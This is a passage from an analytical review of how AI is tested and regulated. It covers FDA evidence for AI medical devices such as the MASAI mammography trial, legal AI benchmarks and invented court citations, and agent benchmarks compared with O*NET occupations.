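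The title therefore claims more than the method can support. The three trials would not include one that recorded deaths as a secondary result, or one whose registration number is missing from the FDA's page, perhaps because it began after clearance. The count of three could also be too high, since a trial was eligible even if it had reported no results.

The count of 34 by Abulibdeh and colleagues is also too low. In the FDA's summaries for devices cleared by July 2023, Lin and colleagues found 53 devices with at least some prospective data, meaning data that researchers had planned in advance to collect. Their count is higher, even though Abulibdeh and colleagues covered almost twice as many devices, because a study can be prospective without a registration number in the summary. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not examine any devices without AI, so their count cannot show whether AI devices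 are tested less than other devices.

### What the FDA's summaries report

Lin and colleagues read the summaries for 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. The summaries reported a study design for 368 devices (53.3 percent) and the demographic characteristics of the people studied for 31 (4.5 percent). Six devices, or 0.9 percent of the 691, had a reported randomised trial. The paper gives this share as 1.6 percent because it counts only the 368 devices with a reported study design. The lower figure is the better measure of coverage because it includes the 323 devices with no reported design.

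Lin and colleagues also found three devices with patient outcomes, but this doesn't confirm the count of three in the title of the later paper by Abulibdeh and colleagues. Lin's team counted outcomes mentioned in the summaries and included vital signs, which Abulibdeh's team would have excluded unless they were linked to a clinical event.

Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 505 had a clinical performance study. For another 218, almost a quarter of the total, the maker stated that it had done no such study. The summaries of the remaining 180 didn't mention one, so it is unclear whether one was done.

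| Source | Devices | What counted | Number | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Any study design reported | 368 | 53.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Some prospective data | 53 | 7.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Randomised trial | 6 | 0.9% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | Clinical performance study | 505 | 55.9% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | Randomised trial | 12 | 1.3% |
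| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Linked registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Patient outcome as primary endpoint | 3 | 0.2% |

Windecker and colleagues also report that makers recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a clinical study and 7.8 percent of those without one. This difference does not establish that testing prevents recalls, because two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others. Lin and colleagues list recalls for weak batteries and faulty locks, which a study of how well the software reads scans would not have caught.

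Clinical testing has become more common in at least one field, orthopaedics. Lee, Jay and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found that 62.2 percent of orthopaedic AI devices cleared from 2017 to 2019 had no clinical testing, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those cleared from 2022 to 2024. Most of the testing used existing patient data. Only six of the 70 devices in the study had a prospective trial, and four of those were cleared in 2024.

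### MASAI: a trial with 105,934 women

Transpara, a program that helps radiologists read mammograms, has FDA clearance and was tested in MASAI, a very large randomised trial in Sweden. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an early report from MASAI as an example of AI in use, but the trial appears to be missing from their 34 trials. None of the 34 is known to have taken place solely in one country outside the United States.

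Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

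The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round. The trial was designed to test whether reading with AI was not much worse than reading without it, defined as at most 20 percent more interval cancers.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
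| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The upper end is just below the 20 percent limit, so the trial met its goal, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises that analysis and also reports a 44.2 percent reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

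Applying the rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The main result of a trial with more than 100,000 women therefore depends on about 175 cases. The same calculation gives about 75 more cancers found at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer in the interval afterwards. Some of the other 64 may be cancers that the next round would have found anyway, and some may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial covered only one round of screening, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

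MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final results in January 2026, and a cancer charity and public bodies paid for it. It used version 1.7 of the program, and the newest is 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past mammograms, compared the two. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the shares were nearly the same, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent. A cheap test on stored images can therefore give some assurance that an update has not made a program worse, but it can't show how radiologists will work with the new version.

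Even MASAI might not have raised the count of three, because a strict reviewer could class interval cancers as another stand-in for health. The trial did not measure deaths, and the MASAI paper calls it a "screening-accuracy trial".

### When accuracy studies are enough

There is a good case for not requiring outcome trials for many diagnostic tools. Lin and colleagues describe THINQ, a program that analyses brain scans. Its maker compared its results with expert-labelled images and checked that repeated scans gave consistent results. If doctors already use such measurements, a program that makes them equally well doesn't need a trial to show that the measurements help patients. Substantial equivalence is based on the same reasoning.

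Outcome trials for every device would also be impractical. At MASAI's size, trials of all 1,357 devices would need about 144 million participants. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. But 2,000 women in a trial like MASAI would have had about three interval cancers, far too few to compare two ways of reading mammograms.

Makers argue that even the present requirements cause delay. In October 2025, a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology software from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar device and a plan to monitor the new software after sale. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the petition's argument that the US process is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing software, so companies often offer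 American hospitals only part of what their products can do.

The FDA refused to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had looked at all the devices it cleared over several years in one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every application on hold before clearing it, for reasons that included problems with performance tests or their results, even though many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software. This is strong evidence for reviewing each device's accuracy before sale, but it doesn't show whether accuracy is enough.

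Accuracy is not enough when a device changes who looks at the patient or what happens next. Stored mammograms can show how well a program ranks images by risk, but not whether one radiologist using the program will miss more cancers than two working without it. If a program finds more disease than doctors did before, its accuracy does not show whether treating the additional cases helps, because the evidence for treatment comes from the cases doctors used to find. Relying on accuracy also requires an accuracy study on the right patients. There was no clinical study for 218 of the devices Windecker and colleagues examined, and hospitals can rarely tell from the summaries whether the people in a study resembled their own patients.

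### Monitoring after sale

Makers must report harm and malfunctions to the FDA. Lin and colleagues found 489 such reports for 36 of their 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices had none, which is weak evidence that they work well. A broken scanner is obvious, but when software overlooks a tumour, the cancer may not be found until years later, and nobody may connect it with the software. The petitioners had told the FDA that radiologists would readily notice a decline in performance. In refusing the petition, the agency replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when a doctor relies on the software. After a suspicious mammogram, for example, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the patient has cancer.

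The FDA warned in draft guidance from January 2025 that an AI device's performance can decline in use, and said manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). In April 2026 the head of the FDA's device centre said the agency still intended to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after sale.

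Since 2022, the law has allowed a maker to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to a device and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This avoids a new review for every small improvement, but it makes the maker's own tests the main check on later versions.

### Generative AI devices

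The FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lin and colleagues had classed two of their 691 devices as generative, so the definition is not settled. In August, the FDA suggested in a discussion paper that it could judge such devices somewhat as medical schools judge doctors. A device would first go through benchmark tests and then "clinical confirmation" that it works as intended. The amount of evidence required could depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

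The law firm Covington & Burling points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper does not specify how much testing each level of risk would require. It is therefore unclear whether a chatbot for patients would need a study with real users, the kind of test that exposed problems exam questions had missed. The FDA also asks in the paper whether more uncertainty before sale would be acceptable if monitoring afterwards were strong. In April the agency had refused to let makers of radiology software replace its review with their own monitoring plans. The new question is narrower because the FDA would still review the device, but wrong answers would be just as hard to notice in use.

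Many of these devices will run on another company's model, which that company may update at any time. The FDA holds the device maker responsible for testing the finished product and asks how makers could detect such updates. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that none of this is policy yet. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that poorly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients. Any new requirements would apply only to products that count as devices, and a lawyer told MedTech Dive in September that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

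## Legal work: exam questions, commercial tools and the practice of law

Lawyers research the law, draft documents, advise clients, negotiate and argue cases in court. Before most of this work, they have to interview the client to find out what happened. Most tests of legal AI skip the interview and give the system a written set of facts and one question to answer.

### What the legal benchmarks cover

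*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known benchmarks. LegalBench, from which HELM Lite borrowed its five legal tasks, has 162 tasks in English, based mainly on American law. It divides legal reasoning into six types, such as spotting the legal issue in a set of facts, recalling a rule and applying it. LawBench has about 10,000 questions on Chinese law. LexEval, also Chinese, has 14,150 questions that range from memorising statutes to writing documents, and many come from the national exam for lawyers.

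In *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025) sorted the tasks in ten benchmarks into seven abilities: arithmetic, classification, extracting information, knowledge, answering questions, reasoning and retrieval. All ten tested classification, such as deciding what type of clause a contract contains. Few tested arithmetic or knowledge of legal concepts. Negotiating and interviewing are not among the seven abilities.

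Coverage is also uneven across countries. Of the 58 benchmarks and datasets that Hu and colleagues list, 19 come from China and 13 from the United States, or 55 percent together. Brazil, Belgium, South Korea and Myanmar have one each, and no African country appears in the list. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found few tests of human rights or international law. Their pilot benchmark covers only the right to water, and none of the three leading models they tested scored above 58 percent overall.

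Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to ordinary practice. *LexRubric* (2026) has 649 open-ended tasks on Chinese law, taken from legal consultations and exams, with 12,337 expert-written marking criteria. *PLawBench* (2026) covers consultations with the public, case analysis and drafting, and its consultation tasks test whether a model can clarify the key facts. In the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), from the legal AI company Harvey, an AI agent receives a client's files and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo or a court filing, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. Litil Labs' *Malpractice Bench* (2026) puts a model in charge of a simulated client's case for up to 200 turns of emails, phone calls and court filings.

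| Part of the work | Benchmarks | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and analysis | LegalBench, LawBench, LexEval | Answers short questions |
| Drafting | LexEval, PLawBench, LAB | Writes documents from supplied facts |
| Advice | LexRubric, PLawBench, Malpractice Bench | Answers a client's question |
| Client interviews | PLawBench, Malpractice Bench | Clarifies facts, or questions a simulated client |
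| Litigation | LAB, Malpractice Bench | Writes court filings |
| Negotiation | Malpractice Bench | Deals with a simulated opposing lawyer |

The clients and opponents in Malpractice Bench are AI agents. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients got much better results from a medical chatbot than real people did, and simulated clients could be misleading in the same way. Malpractice Bench covered 641 cases across 11 models, about 58 per model. By the rule of three, a model that harmed no client in 58 cases could still harm clients in about 5 percent of cases. A test of this size can still detect gross failures. One model, hired to review four pages, phoned its client 173 times and tried to call the emergency services 85 times.

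Coverage looks better if tasks are weighted by what lawyers currently use AI for. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* cites a survey in which at least half of legal professionals named the same six main uses: reviewing documents, research, summarising, and drafting memos, contracts and letters. All six are paperwork, which benchmarks test well. These weights will go out of date if lawyers start using AI agents for other work, such as phoning clients.

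### What a small jurisdiction lacks

Taiwan shares a language with mainland China but has its own statutes and courts, so a model's LawBench score is weak evidence of how it would do on Taiwanese law. Two earlier Taiwanese collections had 279 and 1,890 professional legal questions, all multiple-choice. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) added 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official exams, 117 essay questions and 14,325 criminal judgments, and tested 13 models.

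The best model answered 81 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. All 13 models got 290 questions wrong, which involved 149 statutes, including the law that governs the National Palace Museum. In one of these questions, a parent gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a business, then dies leaving 3 million. Taiwan's Civil Code treats the business gift, but not the study gift, as an advance on the inheritance, so the sons divide 4.5 million and the one who studied abroad gets 2.25 million. Eleven models halved the 3 million and gave him 1.5 million.

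On the essays, five models passed the threshold for lawyers and none passed the one for judges and prosecutors. The comparison with human candidates is rough, because two language models graded the models' essays while human examiners graded the candidates'. The last part of the test used 535 judgments, five from each of 107 categories of crime. The models had to predict the outcome from the facts and cite the statutes that applied. No model cited the right provisions more than 9.9 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the commercial models, did so 5.7 percent of the time, and 24.1 percent of its citations were to provisions that don't exist.

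These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, and in Taiwan someone can now check by rerunning the test. Most countries are missing from Hu and colleagues' list, and translating another country's benchmark would not fill the gap. When Chen, Yeh and colleagues translated a year of exam questions into English, GPT-4o's average hardly changed, but it did better on statutes modelled on American law and worse where the answer depended on a threshold specific to Taiwan, as in tax law.

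### Tests that don't measure what their names suggest

LexEval includes privacy tasks, but Hu and colleagues point out that these mainly test knowledge of privacy law. A high score doesn't show that a model will keep a law firm's clients' secrets, because a model could recite the statute and still mention one client's settlement in a letter to another. To test for that, an evaluator would have to put a secret in a client's file and see whether it turns up in later work. Even if the model passed, clients' secrets could still come out. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) warns that case details sent to a commercial provider may lose the protection of attorney-client privilege, so a court could order their disclosure.

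A model can do well at predicting judgments by relying on memory instead of legal reasoning. In the Taiwanese test, a small model trained on Taiwanese texts cited statutes most accurately, though it had been among the weakest on the exams. It had probably seen many court judgments in training.

The scoring rule can also be flawed. LexEval marks written answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "The tenant may end the lease" and the model writes "The tenant may not end the lease", the answer scores about 0.92 out of 1 despite meaning the opposite. Hu and colleagues recommend criteria written by legal experts instead, and several newer benchmarks use such criteria.

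### Whole assignments and strict marking

By 1 October 2026, the best model on LegalBench had scored 88.56 percent, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, and two others were less than half a point behind. Scores on LAB look far worse. Its 1,749 tasks have more than 100,000 criteria, about 57 per task, and a model passes a task only if its work meets all of that task's criteria.

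| Who ran LAB | When | Best model | Criteria met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| Artificial Analysis, later version | Late 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |
| Vals AI | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 27.1% |

The first row comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, the second from its current leaderboard, and the third from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*. These sources used different versions of the test, so the rise from 14 to 27 percent can't be read as progress.

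Much of the gap between the pass rates for criteria and for tasks arises because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. If a model met each criterion independently with a probability of 93.6 percent, it would meet all 57 in only about 2 percent of tasks (0.936^57 ≈ 0.023). To pass half the tasks, it would have to meet 98.8 percent of the criteria. The actual pass rate of 14.2 percent is higher than 2 percent, probably because mistakes cluster in the harder tasks.

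A pass mark this strict suits a firm that wants to send work out without reviewing it, but it understates how useful the draft is to a firm whose lawyers check everything. Neither figure distinguishes a missed filing deadline from a missed detail. The benchmark would need to weight errors by the harm they cause to do that.

Vals AI has also worked with NextLadder Ventures to test 23 models on helping people with civil legal problems. The models were better at explaining the law than at telling people where to go for help. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), they met only 30 to 50 percent of the criteria for directing users to local services. Someone facing eviction may need the address of a legal aid office more than a good explanation of housing law.

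### LaborBench and its faulty answer key

The US Department of Labor publishes a yearly comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. It is about 200 pages long, and teams of government lawyers spend more than six months on it. Hariri and Ho turned it into a benchmark called LaborBench. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used LaborBench to test two commercial products that advertise AI surveys of all 50 states, and STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped to build. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and bases its answer on them.

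The benchmark has 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Alabama may recover overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. The researchers compared each system's answers with the department's. Precision is the share of a system's yes answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true yes answers that the system finds. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

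$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

Westlaw AI answered yes too often, so half the states it listed didn't belong. Lexis+ AI left out seven in ten of the states that should have been listed. Westlaw AI has the higher F1 score, but Lexis+ AI has the higher accuracy, because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers.

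Afane and colleagues also report that both products had a lower F1 score than a system that always says yes, which is doubtful for Westlaw. They give the always-yes score as 73 percent in the text and 67 percent in a table, but their error counts suggest it is lower than both. Westlaw gave 596 wrong yes answers at 50 percent precision, so it also gave about 596 right ones. Those were 91 percent of the questions whose correct answer was yes, so there were about 655 such questions out of 1,647, or 40 percent. Always saying yes would then score about 57 percent, below Westlaw's 64.

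The department's answer key marked 181 of STARA's yes answers as wrong, but the researchers found that 135 of them were correct and that the government lawyers had missed the relevant law. For example, the department listed ten states with programmes that help unemployed people start a business, or with laws allowing such programmes, and STARA found five more. For Michigan, the key was wrong on nine of 31 questions.

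The corrections raised only STARA's score, because checking the commercial products' many errors would have taken too long. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms turned out to be correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis and 7 of 9 for STARA. Correcting every score would therefore probably leave STARA well ahead. Nobody rechecked the cases where STARA's and the department's answers were both no, so the answer key may have more omissions.

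The products' settings also mattered. Westlaw accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation they gave the other systems. On a subset of 24 questions, they asked Lexis about three states at a time instead of using the 50-state survey that the company advertises. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent.

### Vendors that stay out of tests

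Afane and colleagues could test Westlaw and Lexis without the vendors' cooperation, but Vals AI's comparisons of legal products have depended on vendors agreeing to take part. The first, from February 2025, compared four tools with lawyers on seven tasks, including summarising documents and marking up contracts. Vals AI reports that Lexis+ AI was in the original evaluation and then withdrew. The second, the *VLAIR* report on legal research, compared three smaller products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. The AI products were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’* points out, however, that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep working on the questions.

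The market leaders were missing from that second report. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* says that some vendors had signed up for legal research when it was part of the first report, but chose not to be included once it became a separate study. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. If vendors tend to withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will be higher than those of the market as a whole.

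Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns Westlaw, argues that developers often tune their systems to benchmarks that do not reflect how legal work is done, and that the systems then fail in ways the benchmarks can't detect. This is a fair criticism of exam questions, and Harvey said something similar when it released LAB, but it is a weaker objection to a test built from questions that come up in private practice. Thomson Reuters also tells law firms that independent benchmarks help them choose tools with confidence.

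Vendors can also object that results go out of date. Vals, for example, ran its research tests in July 2025 and published the results in October. But an old result still shows what customers were paying for at the time, and a vendor with a better version can ask for a new test. A third objection is secrecy. Afane and colleagues call it understandable that companies protect their methods, but want them to publish evaluation results to support their marketing claims. Testers need only the product's answers for this, so the test need not reveal how the product works.

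Independent researchers have tested such tools before. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, covered leading legal research tools, and Afane and colleagues cite it as evidence that performance varies between areas of law. Buyers can also run tests. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, experienced public defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which had access to a small set of relevant briefs, and found problems in 66 percent of the answers. A test like that takes a few lawyers a few days and uses the kind of cases their office handles.

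### Randomised trials, mostly with students

Trials of people working with AI are more common in law than one might expect from the benchmarks. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), about 60 law students drafted documents such as a contract and a client memo, with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

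Newer tools improved quality as well. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues had students do six tasks with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by about 38 to 115 percent with Vincent and 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), students using Vincent produced about as many invented claims and sources as students without AI, while o1-preview added new ones.

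A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota tested whether students still understand the law if AI helps them from the start. About 100 students took part, and AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent, Law360 reported in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The comparison group also had some AI help, since those students could use it to edit their final draft, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI.

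How a tool presents its output can matter as much as the model behind it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. In the paper's own trial, people who used an AI assistant to check debt cases in which the creditor wins because the debtor never responds were faster and more accurate.

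Most of this research uses law students, who are easy to recruit. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) used 164 of them to study whether training helps people use AI well. Of the three earlier studies listed in the default judgments paper, one tested practising lawyers, and it included only four. An experienced lawyer may gain less from a first draft than a student does, but is also more likely to notice when the draft is wrong, so the students' results could overstate or understate the benefit to experienced lawyers. The students also worked on set assignments, so these trials can't show whether clients benefit.

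### Invented citations in court

Evidence from practice comes mostly from failures that a court noticed. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where someone relied on AI-invented material, such as nonexistent precedents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that point.

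The database shows that such errors get past the people who file documents, which a test of the model alone could not show. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. It lists 1,273 cases for the first three quarters of 2026. If people had used AI for 100,000 filings in that time, the rate would be 1.3 percent, and for a million filings it would be 0.13 percent. Cases also go uncounted when neither the judge nor the other side notices the error, or when a court doesn't publish its decision. Charlotin's coverage is strongest in the United States because court information is easier to get there, so the totals can't be used to compare countries.

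Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, since the use of AI has probably grown while the number of cases fell. But a shift to errors that the database is less likely to include would also look like a decline. Looking up a precedent is enough to show that it doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the argument.

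A British collection has the same limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October, including suspected and disputed ones. By Lee's provisional count, 64 percent involve people representing themselves and 18 percent involve lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that this doesn't establish which group makes more mistakes. People without a lawyer may use chatbots far more often, and lawyers may catch more errors before filing.

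## Paid work: agent benchmarks against the whole labor market

O*NET, the US government's catalogue of 1,016 occupations, describes each one by the tasks that workers do, so it can serve as a reference list for all paid work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares it with 43 benchmarks for AI agents. The paper includes benchmarks that require the agent to act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and that have at least some tasks resembling real work.

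### Sorting tasks with a language model

Wang and colleagues built two lists from O*NET. One divides occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. The other divides work into 41 activities, such as getting information or working with computers, which the paper calls skills. OpenAI's GPT-5 read the instructions for a benchmark task and picked every entry that applied. Coverage is the share of entries that at least one task reaches:

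$$c(E,T) = \frac{|\varphi(E)|}{|P(T)|}$$

Here $E$ is a set of tasks, $T$ is one of the two lists, $\varphi(E)$ is the set of entries GPT-5 assigned to those tasks, and $|P(T)|$ is the number of entries on that list. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5 percent of work domains and 85.4 percent of skills. Skill coverage is higher because one task can involve several skills, and because many of O*NET's activities can be either digital or physical.

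The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Three benchmarks supply 68 percent of these, and large benchmarks often repeat similar tasks, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks from the larger ones in batches of five until further batches added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks for GPT-5 to sort.

People checked a sample of the model's sorting. The main text describes two annotators and 90 tasks, while an appendix describes three graduate students and 20 tasks from each benchmark. In both accounts, people and the model agreed about nine times in ten. This is good enough for comparing large groups of tasks, but less reassuring for coverage, because one misplaced task can make a whole job family count as covered. An 8 percent error rate would put more than 700 tasks in the wrong family.

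### Thirteen job families out of 23

The paper defines coverage over "paths" that run down to the most detailed level of each list, which for work domains would mean occupations or even single tasks. The published figures don't fit that definition. The total of 56.5 percent is 13 out of 23, and the domain figure for each of the 43 benchmarks is also a multiple of 1/23, so the unit must be the job family. If Wang and colleagues had counted occupations, nine freelance projects from the Remote Labor Index benchmark would have covered about 160 of the 743 occupations that involve computer use.

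The skill total of 85.4 percent is 35 out of 41 activities. Of the 43 individual skill figures, 40 are multiples of 1/41 and three are multiples of 1/9. O*NET sorts the 41 activities into nine broader groups, so the table seems to mix the two levels.

| Benchmark | Tasks sorted | Job families covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 220 | 47.8% (11 of 23) | 58.5% (24 of 41) |
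| Sotopia (social situations) | 300 | 39.1% (9 of 23) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| Behavior-1K (simulated everyday activities) | 50 | 39.1% (9 of 23) | 22.2% (2 of 9) |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 9 | 21.7% (5 of 23) | 17.1% (7 of 41) |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 300 | 13.0% (3 of 23) | 17.1% (7 of 41) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 56.5% (13 of 23) | 85.4% (35 of 41) |

This standard is lenient because one task is enough to cover a whole job family, which contains 44 occupations on average. A contract-review task would cover all legal work, including the work of judges and mediators.

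The paper doesn't report coverage by occupation, which could be far lower than coverage by occupational family. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 of the 1,016 occupations, so the benchmarks reach at least 4 percent. If they reached every occupation in the 13 covered families, and all families were the same size, the figure would be 56.5 percent. The true figure is probably in the lower part of this range, because the benchmarks have few tasks in most families.

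Even the count of 13 looks odd next to the individual figures. GDPval covers 11 families and Behavior-1K covers nine, so within a total of 13 they must share at least seven. That is a surprising amount of overlap between office documents and simulated everyday activities. Either GPT-5 classified loosely or the total leaves something out.

### Where the tasks are concentrated

The distribution of tasks is more informative than the totals, and a few sorting errors hardly affect it. Wang and colleagues found that computing and mathematics, mainly programming, dominate the benchmarks, although they account for only 7.6 percent of US employment. The benchmarks include very little work from three other job families, even though most of the work in those families is digital.

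| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column gives shares of 19,179 examples. This is more than GPT-5 sorted, presumably because a task counts once for each family it belongs to. Legal work's 0.3 percent is about 58 examples.

Law is better tested than this suggests. The 43 benchmarks don't include LegalBench or the other legal collections, most of which ask for a single answer and so don't count as tests of agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many neglected fields already have good tests of small, single-step tasks. The set also lacks APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best score on APEX-Agents was 30 percent in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists a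 model at 75.5 percent, though on a revised version of the test.

Management also has a newer test. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used 615 questions from business school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who works badly with others. The best of three models met 88.4 percent of the marking criteria but gave a fully complete answer to only 49.6 percent of the questions. Each question comes with a written case that contains the information the model needs, whereas a manager would first have to find out from the staff what the problem was.

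The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, makes the imbalance look worse than it is by contrasting agent benchmarks' focus on programming with the 92.4 percent of employment elsewhere. Much of that employment is physical work that no software agent could do, so digital work would be a fairer comparison.

The paper also reports that benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together make up less than 5 percent of employment, although the separate figures of 3.1 and 2.4 percent add up to 5.5. Wang and colleagues weighted each occupation's employment by how important O*NET rates the skill in that occupation, so these figures are not shares of workers. If 41 skills share 100 percent, the average skill gets 2.4 percent, and two average skills would come to about 5. The benchmarks do concentrate on these two skills, but the low employment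 figure mostly reflects the number of skills on the list.

Tasks in the less-tested families also tend to be simple. Wang and colleagues used records of agents at work to break tasks into small steps, such as finding a file or changing a font. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had at most six steps, compared with 14 for implementing a machine-learning algorithm.

### GDPval and SWE-bench

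SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems that users reported in real software projects. It has 2,294 tasks. Developers usually quote results from SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 tasks, all from Python projects. Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0 percent of those 500 in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). GDPval has fewer tasks than the full SWE-bench but covers 11 job families instead of three.

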